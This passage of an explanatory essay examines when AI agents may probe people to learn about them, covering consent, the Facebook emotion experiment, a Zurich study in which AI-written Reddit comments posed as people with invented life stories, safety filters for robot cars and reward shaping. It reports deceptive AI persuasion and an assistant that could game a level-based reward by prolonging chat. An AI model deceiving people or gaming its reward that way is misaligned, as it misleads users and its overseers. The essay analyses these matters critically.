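In these cases the guest or the colleague can usually tell what is going on, can easily decline, and can do the same in return. An agent's probe may lack all three features. The agent can run one probe on a million people, store every reaction and reveal nothing about itself. The premise is more plausible if it exempts probes that are easy to recognise, easy to decline and no more burdensome than ordinary dealings between people. A plain question then needs no separate permission, because a person who doesn't want to answer can say so. A hidden test of prices still needs permission, as does a robot car's nudge,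 which the other driver can see but can't decline without risking a collision.

A company can object to the third premise by replying that adults are bound by contracts they haven't read, and that anyone who dislikes the terms can leave. That may be a good defence in a dispute over a bill, but in 2014 it became a public question whether it is enough for an experiment.

### Facebook's experiment on emotions

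For one week in January 2012, Facebook altered what 689,003 people saw in their News Feed, the main place where users read their friends' posts. In *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*, Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014) tested whether emotions can spread through text alone. A program classed a post as positive or negative if it contained at least one word from a list. One group saw fewer positive posts and another saw fewer negative ones. Each post of the targeted kind had a 10% to 90% chance, depending on the user, of being left out each time the feed loaded, but it remained visible on the friend's own page. Each group had a control group whose feeds left out a similar share of posts at random.

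People who saw fewer positive posts used about 1 fewer positive word and 0.4 more negative words per 1,000 in their own updates. People who saw fewer negative posts used 0.7 fewer negative words and 0.6 more positive words per 1,000. The largest of these effects was 0.02 standard deviations. The smallest was reported as 0.001 but was probably nearer 0.01, judging by the test result printed beside it. Removing positive posts had a bigger effect on how much people wrote, which fell by 3.3%.

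Kramer and colleagues concluded that emotions are contagious online. Word counts are indirect evidence of this, because people may match the tone of their feed without feeling any different. The small average effects also don't show that the experiment was harmless. A week of gloomier posts could have affected someone who was already depressed more than the average user, and the paper reports nothing about such users. The researchers themselves argued that even tiny effects matter at Facebook's scale.

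Their paper stated that the work was consistent with Facebook's Data Use Policy, which every user accepts when opening an account, and that accepting it constituted informed consent. It did not meet the standard above. Nobody told the users that an experiment was under way, what it was for or how long it would last, so they couldn't understand what they were supposed to be agreeing to. Forbes reported in 2014 that the policy in force during the experiment didn't mention research, and that Facebook added the word four months later. Including it earlier would hardly have helped, since "research" doesn't tell people that a program may filter their friends' posts by mood. Users couldn't withdraw from an experiment they didn't know about, and leaving Facebook would have cut them off from friends.

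After a public outcry, the journal attached a warning to the paper but didn't retract it. In the warning, *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*, editor-in-chief Verma (2014) wrote that Facebook's methods may not have been "fully consistent with the principles of obtaining informed consent" and letting people opt out. Verma noted that Facebook, as a private company, had no obligation to follow the US rules for research on people, and that Cornell University, where two of the researchers worked, had treated the experiment as Facebook's internal project.

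So the third premise passes this test. Accepting the terms may allow a company to change its product, but it doesn't show that users agreed to the particular thing an experimenter did to them.

### Is a test worse than an untested policy?

If Facebook had hidden some positive posts from everyone and measured nothing, nobody could have accused it of experimenting. In *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments*, Meyer, Heck and colleagues (2019) call this contrast between imposing a policy and testing it the "A/B illusion". Suppose nobody knows whether policy A or policy B is better, and a company could impose either on everyone without objection. In a test, each person gets a policy the company could have imposed on them anyway, and the company finds out which is better.

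In one example, the education company Pearson added encouraging messages to its software for some schools and not for others. Critics condemned the experiment, although probably none would have objected if every student had received the messages. The students who didn't receive them attempted more problems. Without the test, Pearson might have given everyone the worse version.

This is a good argument against singling out randomisation as the problem, but a weaker one against requiring consent. If nobody agreed to the policy or to the test, perhaps the company should have asked in both cases. Meyer and colleagues accept that people can reasonably insist on consenting to untested policies.

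Tests also let a company do things to a few people that it wouldn't dare do to everyone. If Instacart had charged everyone its highest test price for eggs, customers might have noticed and complained together. A test that charges only some of them more is much harder to notice. The argument also assumes that neither option looks worse than the other, which isn't true when an agent explores. In that case, giving everyone the better-looking option would be kinder to the people the agent would otherwise have given the worse-looking one.

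### Do people dislike experiments?

Meyer and colleagues measured how common the reaction is in 16 studies with 5,873 people. Each person read about someone who introduced policy A for everyone, introduced policy B for everyone, or randomly assigned people to A or B to compare them, and rated that decision from 1 (very inappropriate) to 5 (very appropriate). In the first study's scenario, a hospital director wanted to remind doctors of safety precautions. Printing the precautions on the doctors' badges scored 3.93 and putting them on posters scored 4.35, but randomly assigning patients to one or the other scored 2.74. The pattern was the same among health workers and for topics such as genetic testing and retirement plans, but not for a basic income.

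None of the descriptions mentioned consent. The researchers sorted people's explanations by topic in four of the experiments. In those four, 18% of people who had read about a test complained that nobody had asked or notified the people in it, compared with fewer than 1% of those who had read about a policy applied to everyone.

*Critical Condition* (Mislavsky, Dietvorst and Simonsohn, 2019) reached the opposite conclusion in six studies of corporate experiments. When people found every policy in an experiment acceptable, they accepted the experiment too, even if it involved deception, unequal outcomes and a lack of consent. When they found one policy unacceptable, they also rejected the experiment, but less strongly than the policy itself. In Esade's *Why do people hate corporate experiments*, Simonsohn gives the example of an employer that wants its staff to exercise. People would accept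 a test of a €5 reward for going to the gym, but not a test of a fine for staying away, because they object to the fine. On this view, Facebook's mistake was making people's feeds sadder rather than running an experiment.

The two teams disagreed partly about statistics. Suppose 20% of travellers object to a list that starts with an expensive flight, and a different 20% object to one that starts with a slow flight. A test of both lists would then draw objections from 40%, even if nobody minds testing itself. *Experimentation Aversion* (Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn, 2019) therefore argues that researchers should compare each person's rating of the test with their rating of the policy they like least. Each of Meyer and colleagues' participants had rated only one option, so Dietvorst's team estimated the missing ratings by pairing different people's answers. Across seven scenarios, the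 tests then scored 3.48 and the least-liked policies 3.44, showing no sign of a dislike for experiments. Meyer's team disputed that its analysis needed correcting.

The critics had other doubts about the two remaining scenarios. In the hospital study, for example, only people who read about the test learned that the director had thought of both badges and posters and was withholding one of them from some patients.

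*Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments they compare* (Heck, Chabris and colleagues, 2020) settled the statistical question by having 1,955 people rate all the options in a scenario side by side.

| Scenario | Own least-liked policy | Test | Rated the test below both policies | Ranked the test best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital safety reminders | 3.63 | 3.33 | 37% | 37% |
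| Blood pressure drugs | 3.86 | 3.47 | 40% | 59% |
| Genetic testing | 3.65 | 3.17 | 46% | 23% |
| Retirement plans | 3.77 | 3.36 | 42% | 34% |
| Self-driving cars | 3.31 | 3.62 | 22% | 42% |

In four of the five scenarios, people on average rated the test lower than the policy they liked least. But people were divided. In the drug scenario, a majority thought the test was the best option, while a large minority rated it below both alternatives.

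Later studies haven't settled the argument. *Experiment aversion does not appear to generalize* (Mazar, Elbaek and Mitkidis, 2023) reports seven studies that varied the wording, the countries and the possible answers. According to Aarhus University's *Researchers dismantle research bomb*, only the exact repetition of an original study found experiment aversion. Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023), in *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon*, reply that the other six changed so many things at once that nobody can tell which change mattered, and that some of their measures did show aversion. Vogt, Heck and colleagues (2024), in *Aversion to pragmatic randomised controlled trials*, surveyed 2,909 members of the public and 2,149 clinicians about medical and public health trials. Depending on the trial, 28% to 57% rated the trial below the option they liked least,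 and 6% to 35% rated it above the option they liked most. People showed the least aversion to trials of new drugs and vaccines for COVID-19, perhaps because experts clearly didn't know the answer yet.

People may also choose experiments that they would call inappropriate. In *Revealed preferences for policy experiments*, Chlond, Goeschl and Lohse (2025) asked Germans how an aid programme should encourage poor households to replace old fridges. The options included a letter for everyone, a reminder inside every fridge, and an experiment that randomly assigned households to one or the other. Only 39% picked the experiment as the most moral option, but 61% of a separate group said they would choose it. The researchers then gave 500 other people a real choice that might decide how the programme treated 200 households, and 72% chose the experiment. So did 67% of 75 policy-makers and welfare staff.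 Money may explain some of this support, since participants could later earn more by predicting the results correctly.

The studies suggest that people do dislike experiments as such in some settings, but that this dislike depends on the wording and many will set it aside when they want the answer. What a test does to people probably matters more. The studies don't establish whether an agent needs consent, because the people who voted for the fridge experiment weren't the ones whose fridges were in it, and a majority can't give permission on behalf of someone who would refuse. Surveys that ask about consent directly give clearer evidence. *Patients' beliefs regarding informed consent for low-risk pragmatic trials* (Dal-Ré, Carcas and colleagues, 2017) cites American and Spanish data suggesting that most of the public wants written consent even for low-risk medical trials.

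### When telling people would spoil the result

Telling people about a probe can defeat its purpose. A traveller who knows that the assistant is testing the order in which it lists flights may scroll past the first one on principle, so the company will learn how people behave when they know about a test.

The Belmont Report allows researchers to withhold information from participants only if the research truly requires it, the hidden part carries no more than minimal risk, and there is a suitable plan for telling people afterwards. Inconvenience to the researchers doesn't count as a need, and they must answer direct questions about the study truthfully. People can often still agree in advance to join a study, knowing that they will learn some of its features later. The travel company could therefore ask users to join a month of tests without saying that it will vary the order of flights.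 Users would know that they were in an experiment and could leave.

Researchers at the University of Zurich tested whether AI-written comments could change people's minds on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with about 3.8 million members. People post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to anyone who changes their mind. Over four months from November 2024, the researchers posted 1,783 AI-written comments from accounts that posed as ordinary members, and counted the deltas they received. Some accounts had invented life stories, including those of a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor and a black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. For some comments, a second language model first estimated the original poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their old posts. The researchers' instructions to that model stated that the users had given informed consent,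 though none had.

In a draft paper, the researchers reported that the AI comments changed people's minds three to six times as often as comments by human members. The story of a rape survivor may have persuaded readers whom the reasoning alone wouldn't have convinced, so this result doesn't show that the AI argued better.

The researchers told the forum's moderators about the experiment in March 2025, after it had ended. They apologised for breaking the forum's rules on AI-written comments but defended the study. They argued that people who knew about the experiment would not have behaved naturally, and that the public needed to know how persuasive such systems are because malicious users could already be exploiting them. They also said they had checked every comment for harmful content before it was posted.

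The moderators made the matter public in April. They said they would have refused permission, and they filed a complaint and asked the university to prevent publication. They pointed out that OpenAI had studied persuasion using posts downloaded from the same forum, without experimenting on its members. Reddit banned the accounts, and its chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and announced legal demands. The university issued a warning to the lead researcher, but at first maintained that the risks were minimal and that suppressing the results would be disproportionate. After the outcry, the researchers decided not to publish, and the university promised stricter reviews and coordination with online communities before such studies.

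The researchers were right that labelling each comment would have ruined the measurement. But they could have recruited volunteers to debate with strangers, telling them that some might be AI and that they would learn which ones afterwards. Zhan and colleagues' participants likewise knew they were in a study, though not what it was for. Volunteers may be more suspicious than people on a forum, which would have made the results less realistic. That loss might justify keeping some details secret, but it can't justify the invented life stories, because the researchers could have tested the AI's arguments without them.

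### Why more requests can mean less consent

Asking users for consent before every probe doesn't ensure that they agree to it, because people who see the same request again and again stop reading it. Suppose 70% of users would agree to a probe if they understood it and 30% would refuse. If everyone reads the request, only the 70% say yes. If only 10% of each group read it and the rest click yes to dismiss it, 97% of users say yes, including nine in ten of those who would have refused. More than a quarter of the recorded consents then come from people who would object, and the company has learned almost nothing about who they are.

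Asking for consent also burdens the user. If an assistant asks permission for 30 probes an hour and each request takes five seconds to read and answer, the user spends about 4% of the hour answering them.

This objection shows that consent can't work as a stream of pop-ups, but not that the agent may go ahead without permission. If a service probes people so often that they can't keep track, the company could also respond by probing less.

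### Forms of consent

Asking for consent just before a probe works best when the probe is rare and imposes a serious burden. If the assistant proposes trying an unfamiliar airline on a non-refundable ticket, the user can weigh that specific flight and its risk. Asking doesn't work for a probe that depends on surprise or lasts two seconds.

With standing consent, the user agrees once to a described range of probes. The travel assistant might ask, "May I sometimes change the order of flights to learn what you care about? I'll do this at most once a day, I won't change any prices, and you can stop it in settings." This request is far more specific than terms of service, and the user has a reason to read it because it appears only once. But the consent can become outdated. Someone who agreed in January may have forgotten by June, or may have started booking trips for a sick parent, for whom a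 poor first suggestion matters more. So the agreement should expire, and the assistant should ask again before it tries anything outside the range.

An opt-out includes everyone who doesn't object. Companies like it because it keeps the sample large, and it can prevent the distortion that arises when some groups volunteer more readily than others. Suppose that 60% of travellers prefer speed and the rest prefer a low price, and that the company invites people to join its test of the two lists. If 20% of the first group and 45% of the second accept, only 40% of the people in the test prefer speed. With the booking rates used earlier, putting the cheap flight first would then win by 62% to 48%, although it loses by the same margin among all travellers. But people who don't object haven't necessarily agreed, since many will never see the notice. An opt-out gives them a way to withdraw but does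 little for disclosure or understanding, so it suits only probes that hardly anyone would mind.

Debriefing people, or telling them about the experiment afterwards, preserves the measurement. *An Overview of Innovative Approaches to Support Timely and Agile Health Communication* recommends debriefing for experiments that advance disclosure would spoil, and notes that people in A/B tests on social media are rarely aware of them. Debriefing lets a person correct a false belief, delete an answer or complain, but it comes too late to count as permission. A forum member who told her own story to an invented rape survivor can't take the conversation back. Debriefing can complete the disclosure for people who agreed in advance to a study that keeps some details secret, but it can't replace that agreement.

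A community can also decide through its representatives, as the moderators of r/changemyview could have done if the researchers had asked them. Moderators know the forum's rules and what its members are sensitive about, and they can negotiate conditions or refuse. But they can't consent to everything on members' behalf. They might reasonably allow AI comments for a month if a notice at the top of the forum told members to expect them, since anyone who disliked this could stay away. Their approval wouldn't entitle anyone to deceive a particular member by posing as a rape survivor, because that member never agreed to it and the moderators have no authority over what she may believe.

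### An agent that probes many times an hour

A combination of several forms of consent might be enough for an assistant that probes all day, though no single form is. Standing consent could cover small variations, such as reordering a list of flights. The assistant would ask before any probe that costs money, touches on health or is hard to undo. Users could also read a log of its probes and switch probing off if they didn't like what they found.

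The hardest problem is that a user can agree to each small probe without agreeing to what the probes reveal together. A user may be happy for an assistant to vary the order in which it lists flights, and may not object to any one of a thousand variations. But from the user's reactions to all of them, the assistant might work out that the user is short of money or buys carelessly late at night. Standing consent should therefore cover what the agent may infer and how it may use those inferences, as well as what it may do. An agent that had promised "I'll use this only to rank your flights" would then not be allowed to build a profile of the user's finances, even if every probe behind it was harmless.

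Withdrawing consent also gets harder over time. The assistant can immediately stop probing and delete what it has inferred about the user. But if the company has already used the user's reactions to adjust its predictions for everyone, removing that person's influence may be impractical. An honest company would tell users this when it first asks for their consent.

### People who never signed up

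When a robot car nudges towards a driver in the next lane to learn how they will react, its passenger's consent doesn't cover that driver. The driver has no relationship with the passenger, and no account or settings page with the company that makes the car. Asking on the spot would distract someone at the wheel. An opt-out would require the car to recognise each driver who had registered an objection, which would take more surveillance than the nudge. Telling the driver afterwards would require a way to trace them.

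The remaining option is consent by the community. A city or road authority could decide in public which manoeuvres robot cars may use to test other drivers, and require visible markings on the cars. Under the Belmont Report, anyone who decides for a person who can't consent, such as an unconscious patient, should be likely to understand that person's situation and act in their interest, and should be able to watch the research and withdraw them from it. The car's maker plainly doesn't meet this standard, but a road authority that receives reports of near misses and can suspend the tests comes closer.

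Even so, a driver who disagrees with the authority's decision can't stay off the roads, so the authority's approval doesn't amount to that driver's informed consent. This is a reason to limit such probes to what drivers already accept from one another, such as signalling early and waiting to see who makes room. If a company wants to know how people react to being cut off, it can pay volunteers to drive on a closed track.

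## Setting limits on what an agent may do to learn

A traveller who agrees to occasional tests hasn't said how many there may be or how unpleasant they may get, and the driver in the next lane hasn't agreed to anything. In both cases somebody has to limit what the agent may do. There are several kinds of limit, and each still allows some actions that it should prevent.

### Weights, prices, ceilings, budgets and bans

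A designer can add gaining information to the agent's other goals and give it a weight, as in the 2016 robot car. Sunberg and Kochenderfer note that suitable weights are often difficult to choose before solving the problem, and Wang and colleagues set the safety weight in their probing car by trial and error. Naveed, Singh and colleagues (2026) add in *Trajectory Planning for Safe Dual Control with Active Exploration* that a weighted planner may keep gathering information that no longer helps with the task.

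Penalizing an agent for burdening people gives it a reason to spare them. Sunberg and Kochenderfer's simulated car loses points whenever any car on the road, including itself, brakes harder than 4 m/s² or drops below 15 m/s. But it loses no points for making another driver brake at 3.9 m/s², and the penalty at any moment is the same whether one driver has to brake hard or five do. A penalty also allows the agent to impose any burden, however heavy, if the expected benefit is larger than the penalty.

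A hard ceiling on risk forbids any action whose chance of serious harm exceeds a set level, whatever its benefits. It doesn't prevent harms that are certain but minor, such as the annoyance of being asked the same question every morning. The ceiling should apply to the total risk over a period, because small risks add up. If each of 100 probes has an independent 1% chance of causing serious harm, the chance that at least one does is 63%.

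A budget limits the number of probes per person or per week, but a plain question and a fake cancellation notice would each count as one probe, and ten companies with a budget of three each could probe the same person thirty times. A designer can instead limit the total burden. Naveed and colleagues do something similar for drones and racing cars, with a budget for how much exploration may set back the mission. Their planner proposes informative manoeuvres and pairs each with a backup. It discards the pairs it can't verify as safe, then those whose predicted setback to the mission would exceed the budget. It then picks the remaining manoeuvre that should reduce uncertainty most, with a preference for short ones. If none remains, it carries on without exploring. *A Formal gatekeeper Framework for Safe Dual Control with Active Exploration* (2025) presents an earlier version of this method.

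The budget limits the predicted burden, because the actual burden depends on facts the vehicle doesn't know yet, in this case air drag and tyre friction. The method assumes that these stay constant, but people's patience changes. If an assistant has a budget of 5 points and predicts a burden of 1 point per question, it will ask five questions. If the true burden is 3 points per question, the user bears 15 points. The planner also gathers as much information as the budget allows, even when the information isn't useful.

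A ban rules out certain kinds of probe, such as those that deceive people, have irreversible effects or target vulnerable people. It still works when the agent's estimates of benefit and burden are unreliable, but it covers only the probes it describes. A ban on deception, for example, may miss a sympathetic question that draws out personal details but contains no false statement. An agent also has to know who is vulnerable before it can avoid probing them, and finding out may require the probing that the ban forbids. It would be safer to let people declare a vulnerability themselves, or to ban the probes most likely to harm vulnerable people, no matter who is being probed.

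### What four rules would choose

Suppose the travel assistant has three ways to find out whether a user prefers speed or a low price. It can watch which flights the user opens, ask ten questions about travel preferences, or offer the fast flight as a test and make a non-refundable booking as soon as the user taps "yes". The numbers below are invented. Value is the expected improvement over booking immediately, risk is the chance of buying a ticket by accident, and burden includes the average cost of that risk.

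| Way to learn | Information gain (bits) | Value to the user | Burden | Risk | Net value | Net value plus 0.5 per bit | Chosen by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watch | 0.12 | 2.0 | 0.1 | 0% | 1.9 | 1.96 | Net value with a 1% risk ceiling |
| Ask ten questions | 3.0 | 4.7 | 3.0 | 0% | 1.7 | 3.2 | Maximum information gain; weighted sum |
| Make a test offer | 0.40 | 3.5 | 1.0 | 2% | 2.5 | 2.7 | Net value |

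The ten questions yield the most information because they also cover seats, meals and hotels, which don't matter for this booking. The weighted sum also ranks them first, but it would rank the test offer first if each bit added less than about 0.31 points. Net value gives no credit for useless information, but it allows a one-in-fifty chance of an accidental purchase because it is based only on the average outcome. The ceiling rules out the test offer and leaves watching, which results in the right booking only 70% of the time.

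The table omits a better option, which is to ask a single question about speed and price. With the figures used earlier, this question has a value of 4.5 and a burden of 0.5, so it would rank first under every rule except maximum information gain. An agent can't choose an option it never considers, whichever rule it uses, so designers have to check which options it generates as well as how it scores them.

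### The least intrusive means

Another possible rule is to use the least intrusive method that works well enough. Courts in many countries apply a similar test when a government restricts people's rights. The agent ranks its options from least to most intrusive and uses the first that is good enough. Suppose the assistant needs at least a 90% chance of booking the right flight. Watching the user gives it a 70% chance, asking one question gives 95%, and asking ten gives 97%. The assistant asks one question, because watching falls short of 90% and ten questions would intrude more than necessary.

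This rule can rule out the option with the highest net value. If the right booking were worth 1,000 points instead of 10, the extra 2 percentage points from the longer questionnaire would be worth 20 points, far more than the extra burden of 2.5. Asking ten questions would then have the higher net value, but the least-intrusive rule would still allow only one, which gives the user more protection but a slightly worse expected result.

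The rule that an agent must use the least intrusive means of learning something should also require that the answer be worth the intrusion. If a car can learn whether a driver is daydreaming only by cutting in front of them, then cutting in is the least intrusive means, and the rule alone would permit it. If the answer isn't worth that intrusion, the car should stay in its lane and remain uncertain.

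Starting with the mildest option can also impose more on the user than going straight to a stronger one. An assistant that drops a hint, then makes an offer and finally asks has bothered the user three times, when one question would have been enough. It should compare whole sequences of probes instead of single steps. Reading a user's messages takes none of their time, but many people would rather answer a question than have their messages read, so watching isn't always the least intrusive option. Because people disagree about what is intrusive, the assistant could let each user rank the options.

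### Plans that act and learn at once

An assistant can learn in a separate step before booking, but a self-driving car learns through the same movements it uses to drive. Control engineers have studied such problems since 1960 as dual control, in which one plan both pursues the task and reduces uncertainty. In explicit dual control, the designer adds a reward for gaining information. Implicit dual control has no such reward, so the planner probes only when the information would improve its later actions.

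*Active Uncertainty Reduction for Human-Robot Interaction* (Hu and Fisac, 2022) describes an implicit planner for cars that builds a tree of possible futures. At each branching point, the planner samples a few possibilities for the other driver's hidden state, such as how attentive they are and which lane they prefer. It predicts what the driver would do in each case and how the car's estimate of that state would change. The car can plan a different response for each branch, so when the best responses differ, a movement scores well if it soon reveals which branch the car is on.

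In one simulated overtaking manoeuvre, the car approached along the centre of the road, which helped it work out which lane the driver preferred. When the driver's preference changed, the car turned away in time. With every planner that didn't probe, the car hit the other one.

This kind of planner doesn't need a weight on gaining information, but it tries to improve only the robot's own performance. Hu and Fisac suggest that designers could adapt the method to account for other people's interests.

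### Filters that override a risky probe

A planner can still make a dangerous choice, so engineers may add a safety filter that checks each action before the robot carries it out. *SHARP* (Hu, Nakamura and Fisac, 2021) describes how such a filter replaces the robot's plan with a safe fallback when danger is imminent. *Active Uncertainty Reduction for Safe and Efficient Interaction Planning* (Hu, Isele and colleagues, 2023) combines a safety filter with implicit dual control.

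The filter needs a fallback manoeuvre and a safe set Ω. This set contains only situations from which the fallback can avoid a collision indefinitely, whatever the other driver does within stated limits. At each step, the filter applies this rule:

action = the planned action, if every possible next situation is in Ω; otherwise, the fallback.

For example, if the car plans to nudge towards a driver, the filter checks whether the car could still retreat safely if the driver reacted in the worst way the limits allow. If so, the car nudges; otherwise, it switches to the fallback at once. A car that starts in Ω therefore stays there, because neither the fallback nor any action that passes the filter can take it outside. This proof doesn't depend on the planner, so the filter would prevent collisions even if the car were programmed only to gather information.

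Emergency manoeuvres are often abrupt and inefficient, so the 2023 planner tries to anticipate when the filter would intervene and avoid those situations. In 50 simulated highway runs it had no collisions. Its average cost, which measures how far the car departs from its intended motion and how hard it steers, brakes and accelerates, was 19% lower than that of an unfiltered version tuned to avoid collisions. This measure does not count effects on other drivers, such as making one brake in fright. Engineers call such a filter "least-restrictive" because it interferes as little as possible with the robot's plan, but it may still intrude on the person more than necessary.

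Hu and colleagues also tested their planners, all of which had a filter, against 50 drivers recorded on real roads. The average cost was 1.09 for the planner that anticipated the filter, 1.35 for the implicit planner that didn't, and 1.57 for one with an information reward. The difference between the last two could be due to chance. A recording can't react to a new car, so every driver in this test behaved like someone who hadn't noticed it. The test therefore provides little evidence of how attentive people respond to probes.

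*Safe and Efficient Exploration of Human Models During Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) lets a robot explore only within a hard safety constraint. It also argues that a robot with a better model of a person can work more safely in the same situations.

### What the guarantees assume about people

The filter's proof assumes that the other person's actions, and disturbances such as wind, stay within known limits. Wide limits make the car drive too cautiously, but if they are too narrow, someone may act outside them and the proof will no longer apply.

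Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Deception Game*, try to avoid this dilemma with a filter that accounts for what the car will learn. In their example, a car approaches someone crossing the road, who may be walking at up to 2 m/s or riding a Segway at up to 8 m/s. An ordinary filter prepares for both possibilities throughout the encounter. The new filter ignores a possibility while its probability is below 20%, and prepares for it again if the probability rises. The car also acts to make the person reveal their type when this is critical to passing safely.

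The guarantee depends on nobody doing something that only the types set aside would do, a condition the researchers call the inference hypothesis. In 1,000 simulated encounters that met this condition, the car had no failures and took 4.73 seconds on average, compared with 6.27 for a filter that always prepared for every type. When the simulated people were allowed to behave like types to which the car assigned a probability as low as 5%, the car failed in 3.3% of encounters, while the more cautious filter still never failed. A sudden change of mind could also break the condition, as could a probe that makes a calm person angry.

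*Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference* (Hu, 2026) measures how often such a filter fails instead of assuming that the car judges people correctly. In 20,000 simulated encounters, the car faced a pedestrian that had learned to exploit its weaknesses, partly by keeping it unsure whether the pedestrian was walking or riding. The car collided or left the road 438 times. Hu then used conformal prediction, a statistical method for turning test results into guarantees, to certify that the car would stay safe in at least 97.34% of such encounters. The chance that this figure is too high is at most one in 100,000.

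Most of the failures came from misjudging the pedestrian. The car's inference failed in 475 encounters, and 338 of these (71%) ended badly, compared with about 0.5% of the other encounters. Hu therefore trained a classifier to predict from the starting situation whether the inference would fail, and certified the filter only where the classifier expected it to hold. This raised the certified figure to 99.21% but excluded about 5% of situations. In those, the car can use a more cautious filter or hand control to its driver, though handing over is safe only if the driver is ready.

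The certificate depends on the assumption that the car's actions don't change the overall pattern of encounters. Hu acknowledges that this may fail when the car strongly influences how people behave, and a probe works by influencing behaviour. The figure would still apply if real pedestrians reacted to probes as the simulated one did. But if they grew angry, or learned that the car always backs off and started stepping out more boldly, engineers would have to test and certify the car again. The new tests would remain valid only until people adapted again.

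### Rewarding information only for what it improves

The net-value rule reflects a broader proposal to reward an agent only for the better decisions that information makes possible for the person, never for the information itself. The assistant would then have no reason to find out how much a user earns unless knowing this would lead to a flight that suits the user better.

One objection is that real planners plan too few steps ahead to account for the value of information. A question that improves each of the next ten bookings can justify a heavy burden, but a planner that evaluates only today's booking may not ask it. A reward for information would correct this mistake without requiring the planner to plan further ahead.

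Short-sightedness is a problem. Sunberg and Kochenderfer describe a common shortcut that assumes all uncertainty will disappear after the next step. A planner that uses it never chooses a worse action now in order to learn. Hu and Fisac's tree grows exponentially, so it stops branching after a few steps. Even so, planning each 0.2-second step took their computer about 0.48 seconds with one other person on the road and 4 seconds with three.

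However, planning took just as long with an information reward in those tests, and the car drove less efficiently even after careful tuning. Planners can also look much further ahead. Sunberg and Kochenderfer's planner, rewarded only for safety and for reaching the right lane, sampled likely futures up to 40 steps ahead, or 30 seconds of driving. It matched or outperformed the shortcut. This was an easy test of the proposal, because the car could reach its lane without probes that would lower its reward.

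A planner that can't look far enough ahead needs an estimate of the later benefits. A bonus per bit is a poor estimate because it rewards useful and useless facts equally. The travel company could use earlier users' records to estimate how much knowing a preference improves bookings over the following year, and count this towards the value of the question. The estimate would be zero for facts that never change a booking. An information reward could still help to find promising questions, as long as the assistant chooses which ones to ask by their estimated benefit to the user.

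The company could inflate that estimate by counting ten years of trips, which would make almost any question in the first week seem worthwhile, even if the user never came back. The estimate should cover only the period for which users normally stay, and a limit on total burden should apply regardless. Some short-sightedness may be preferable to too much probing, because users can tell an assistant what it hasn't asked, but people can't stop probing they don't know about.

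The proposal is harder to apply to people the agent doesn't serve, such as the attentive driver who gains nothing from a nudge. If only benefits to the person probed can justify a probe, the car would not be allowed to nudge that driver at all. A weaker version would count the passenger's benefit, subtract the full burden on the driver and cap the driver's risk. The car would then usually signal and wait, since saving the passenger a few seconds rarely outweighs frightening someone else.

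## Training agents to ask and test well

Ordinary training does little to encourage language models to ask questions. Typically, people read a conversation and rank several possible replies, and developers adjust the model towards the kind of reply that ranked highest. Suppose the raters compare "I've found a direct flight for €600" with "Does speed or price matter more to you?" The first reply looks finished, whereas the question makes more work for the user. Raters who can't see what happens next can't credit the question for the better booking it leads to.

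In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) speculate that this is why models often guess what an ambiguous request means. They propose judging a clarifying question only after a simulated user has answered it and the model has replied again. The label depends on whether this last reply is what the user wanted. If booking the fast flight at once satisfies 60% of travellers and asking first satisfies 95%, asking is preferred. When a question and a direct answer do equally well, the direct answer is preferred, which discourages needless questions.

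They tested this on 1,960 factual questions, of which 1,172 had more than one correct answer depending on what the person meant. With the new labels, the models' answers matched the expected ones 4% to 5% better than with labels based on single replies. The models also became 3% more accurate at judging when to ask. The gains are modest, and GPT-4 played the users. The method also looks only one exchange ahead, so it misses questions that are useful only in combination.

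### A reward for learning about the user

Developers could instead score the whole conversation at the end, but then it is hard to tell which of the model's many replies raised or lowered the score. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward* that if most users in training want the same thing, a model can also score fairly well by serving them and never learn to recognise the others.

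Their solution is an extra reward at each turn for learning about the user. They treat the conversation as a POMDP in which the hidden state is the user's type. The agent has a belief b over the possible types, and a function φ(b), called a potential, measures how good that belief is. In one version, φ is the probability given to the user's true type, minus the probability that a random guess would give it. The reward for a turn is

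r = R + γφ(b′) − φ(b),

where R is the ordinary reward, b and b′ are the beliefs before and after the turn, and γ is a discount factor of at most 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Developers can calculate this version of φ during training because they chose each simulated user's type themselves.

Wan and colleagues also tried rewarding the level of knowledge at every turn instead of the improvement. Suppose the travel assistant asks about speed and price, gets a truthful answer, chats about Lisbon for two turns and then books. With γ = 1, the two rewards are:

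| Turn | Belief in the true type afterwards | Reward for improvement | Reward for level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask | 95% | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Chat | 95% | 0 | 0.45 |
| Chat | 95% | 0 | 0.45 |
| Book | 95% | 0 | 0.45 |
| Total | | 0.45 | 1.80 |

An assistant rewarded for the level gains by prolonging the chat, even though it learns nothing more. An assistant rewarded for improvement doesn't.

### Does the bonus change the best policy?

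Wan and colleagues rely on a theorem that adding γφ(b′) − φ(b) to the reward leaves the best policy (the rule for choosing an action in every situation) unchanged. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) proved the original version for agents that can see the whole situation. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping for POMDPs* (Eck, Soh and colleagues, 2013) extended it to agents that have only beliefs about it.

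The theorem works for any bounded φ, even a badly chosen one, because the bonuses cancel. Over a conversation of N turns, each intermediate potential is added once and subtracted once, which leaves

total reward = U + γᴺφ(b_N) − φ(b₀),

where U is the total ordinary reward. The starting belief b₀ is the same whatever the agent does. If the conversation never ended and γ were below 1, γᴺ would shrink to zero. Every policy's total would then change by the same amount, so the best policy would stay the best.

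But real conversations end, and the agent's actions affect φ(b_N). *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example in which an agent chooses between two final states. One has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, while the other has no reward and a potential of 1,000. With γ close to 1, the bonus makes the agent choose the state with no reward. Setting the potential to zero wherever an episode stops fixes this. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the more general condition that the leftover term must not depend on the agent's actions.

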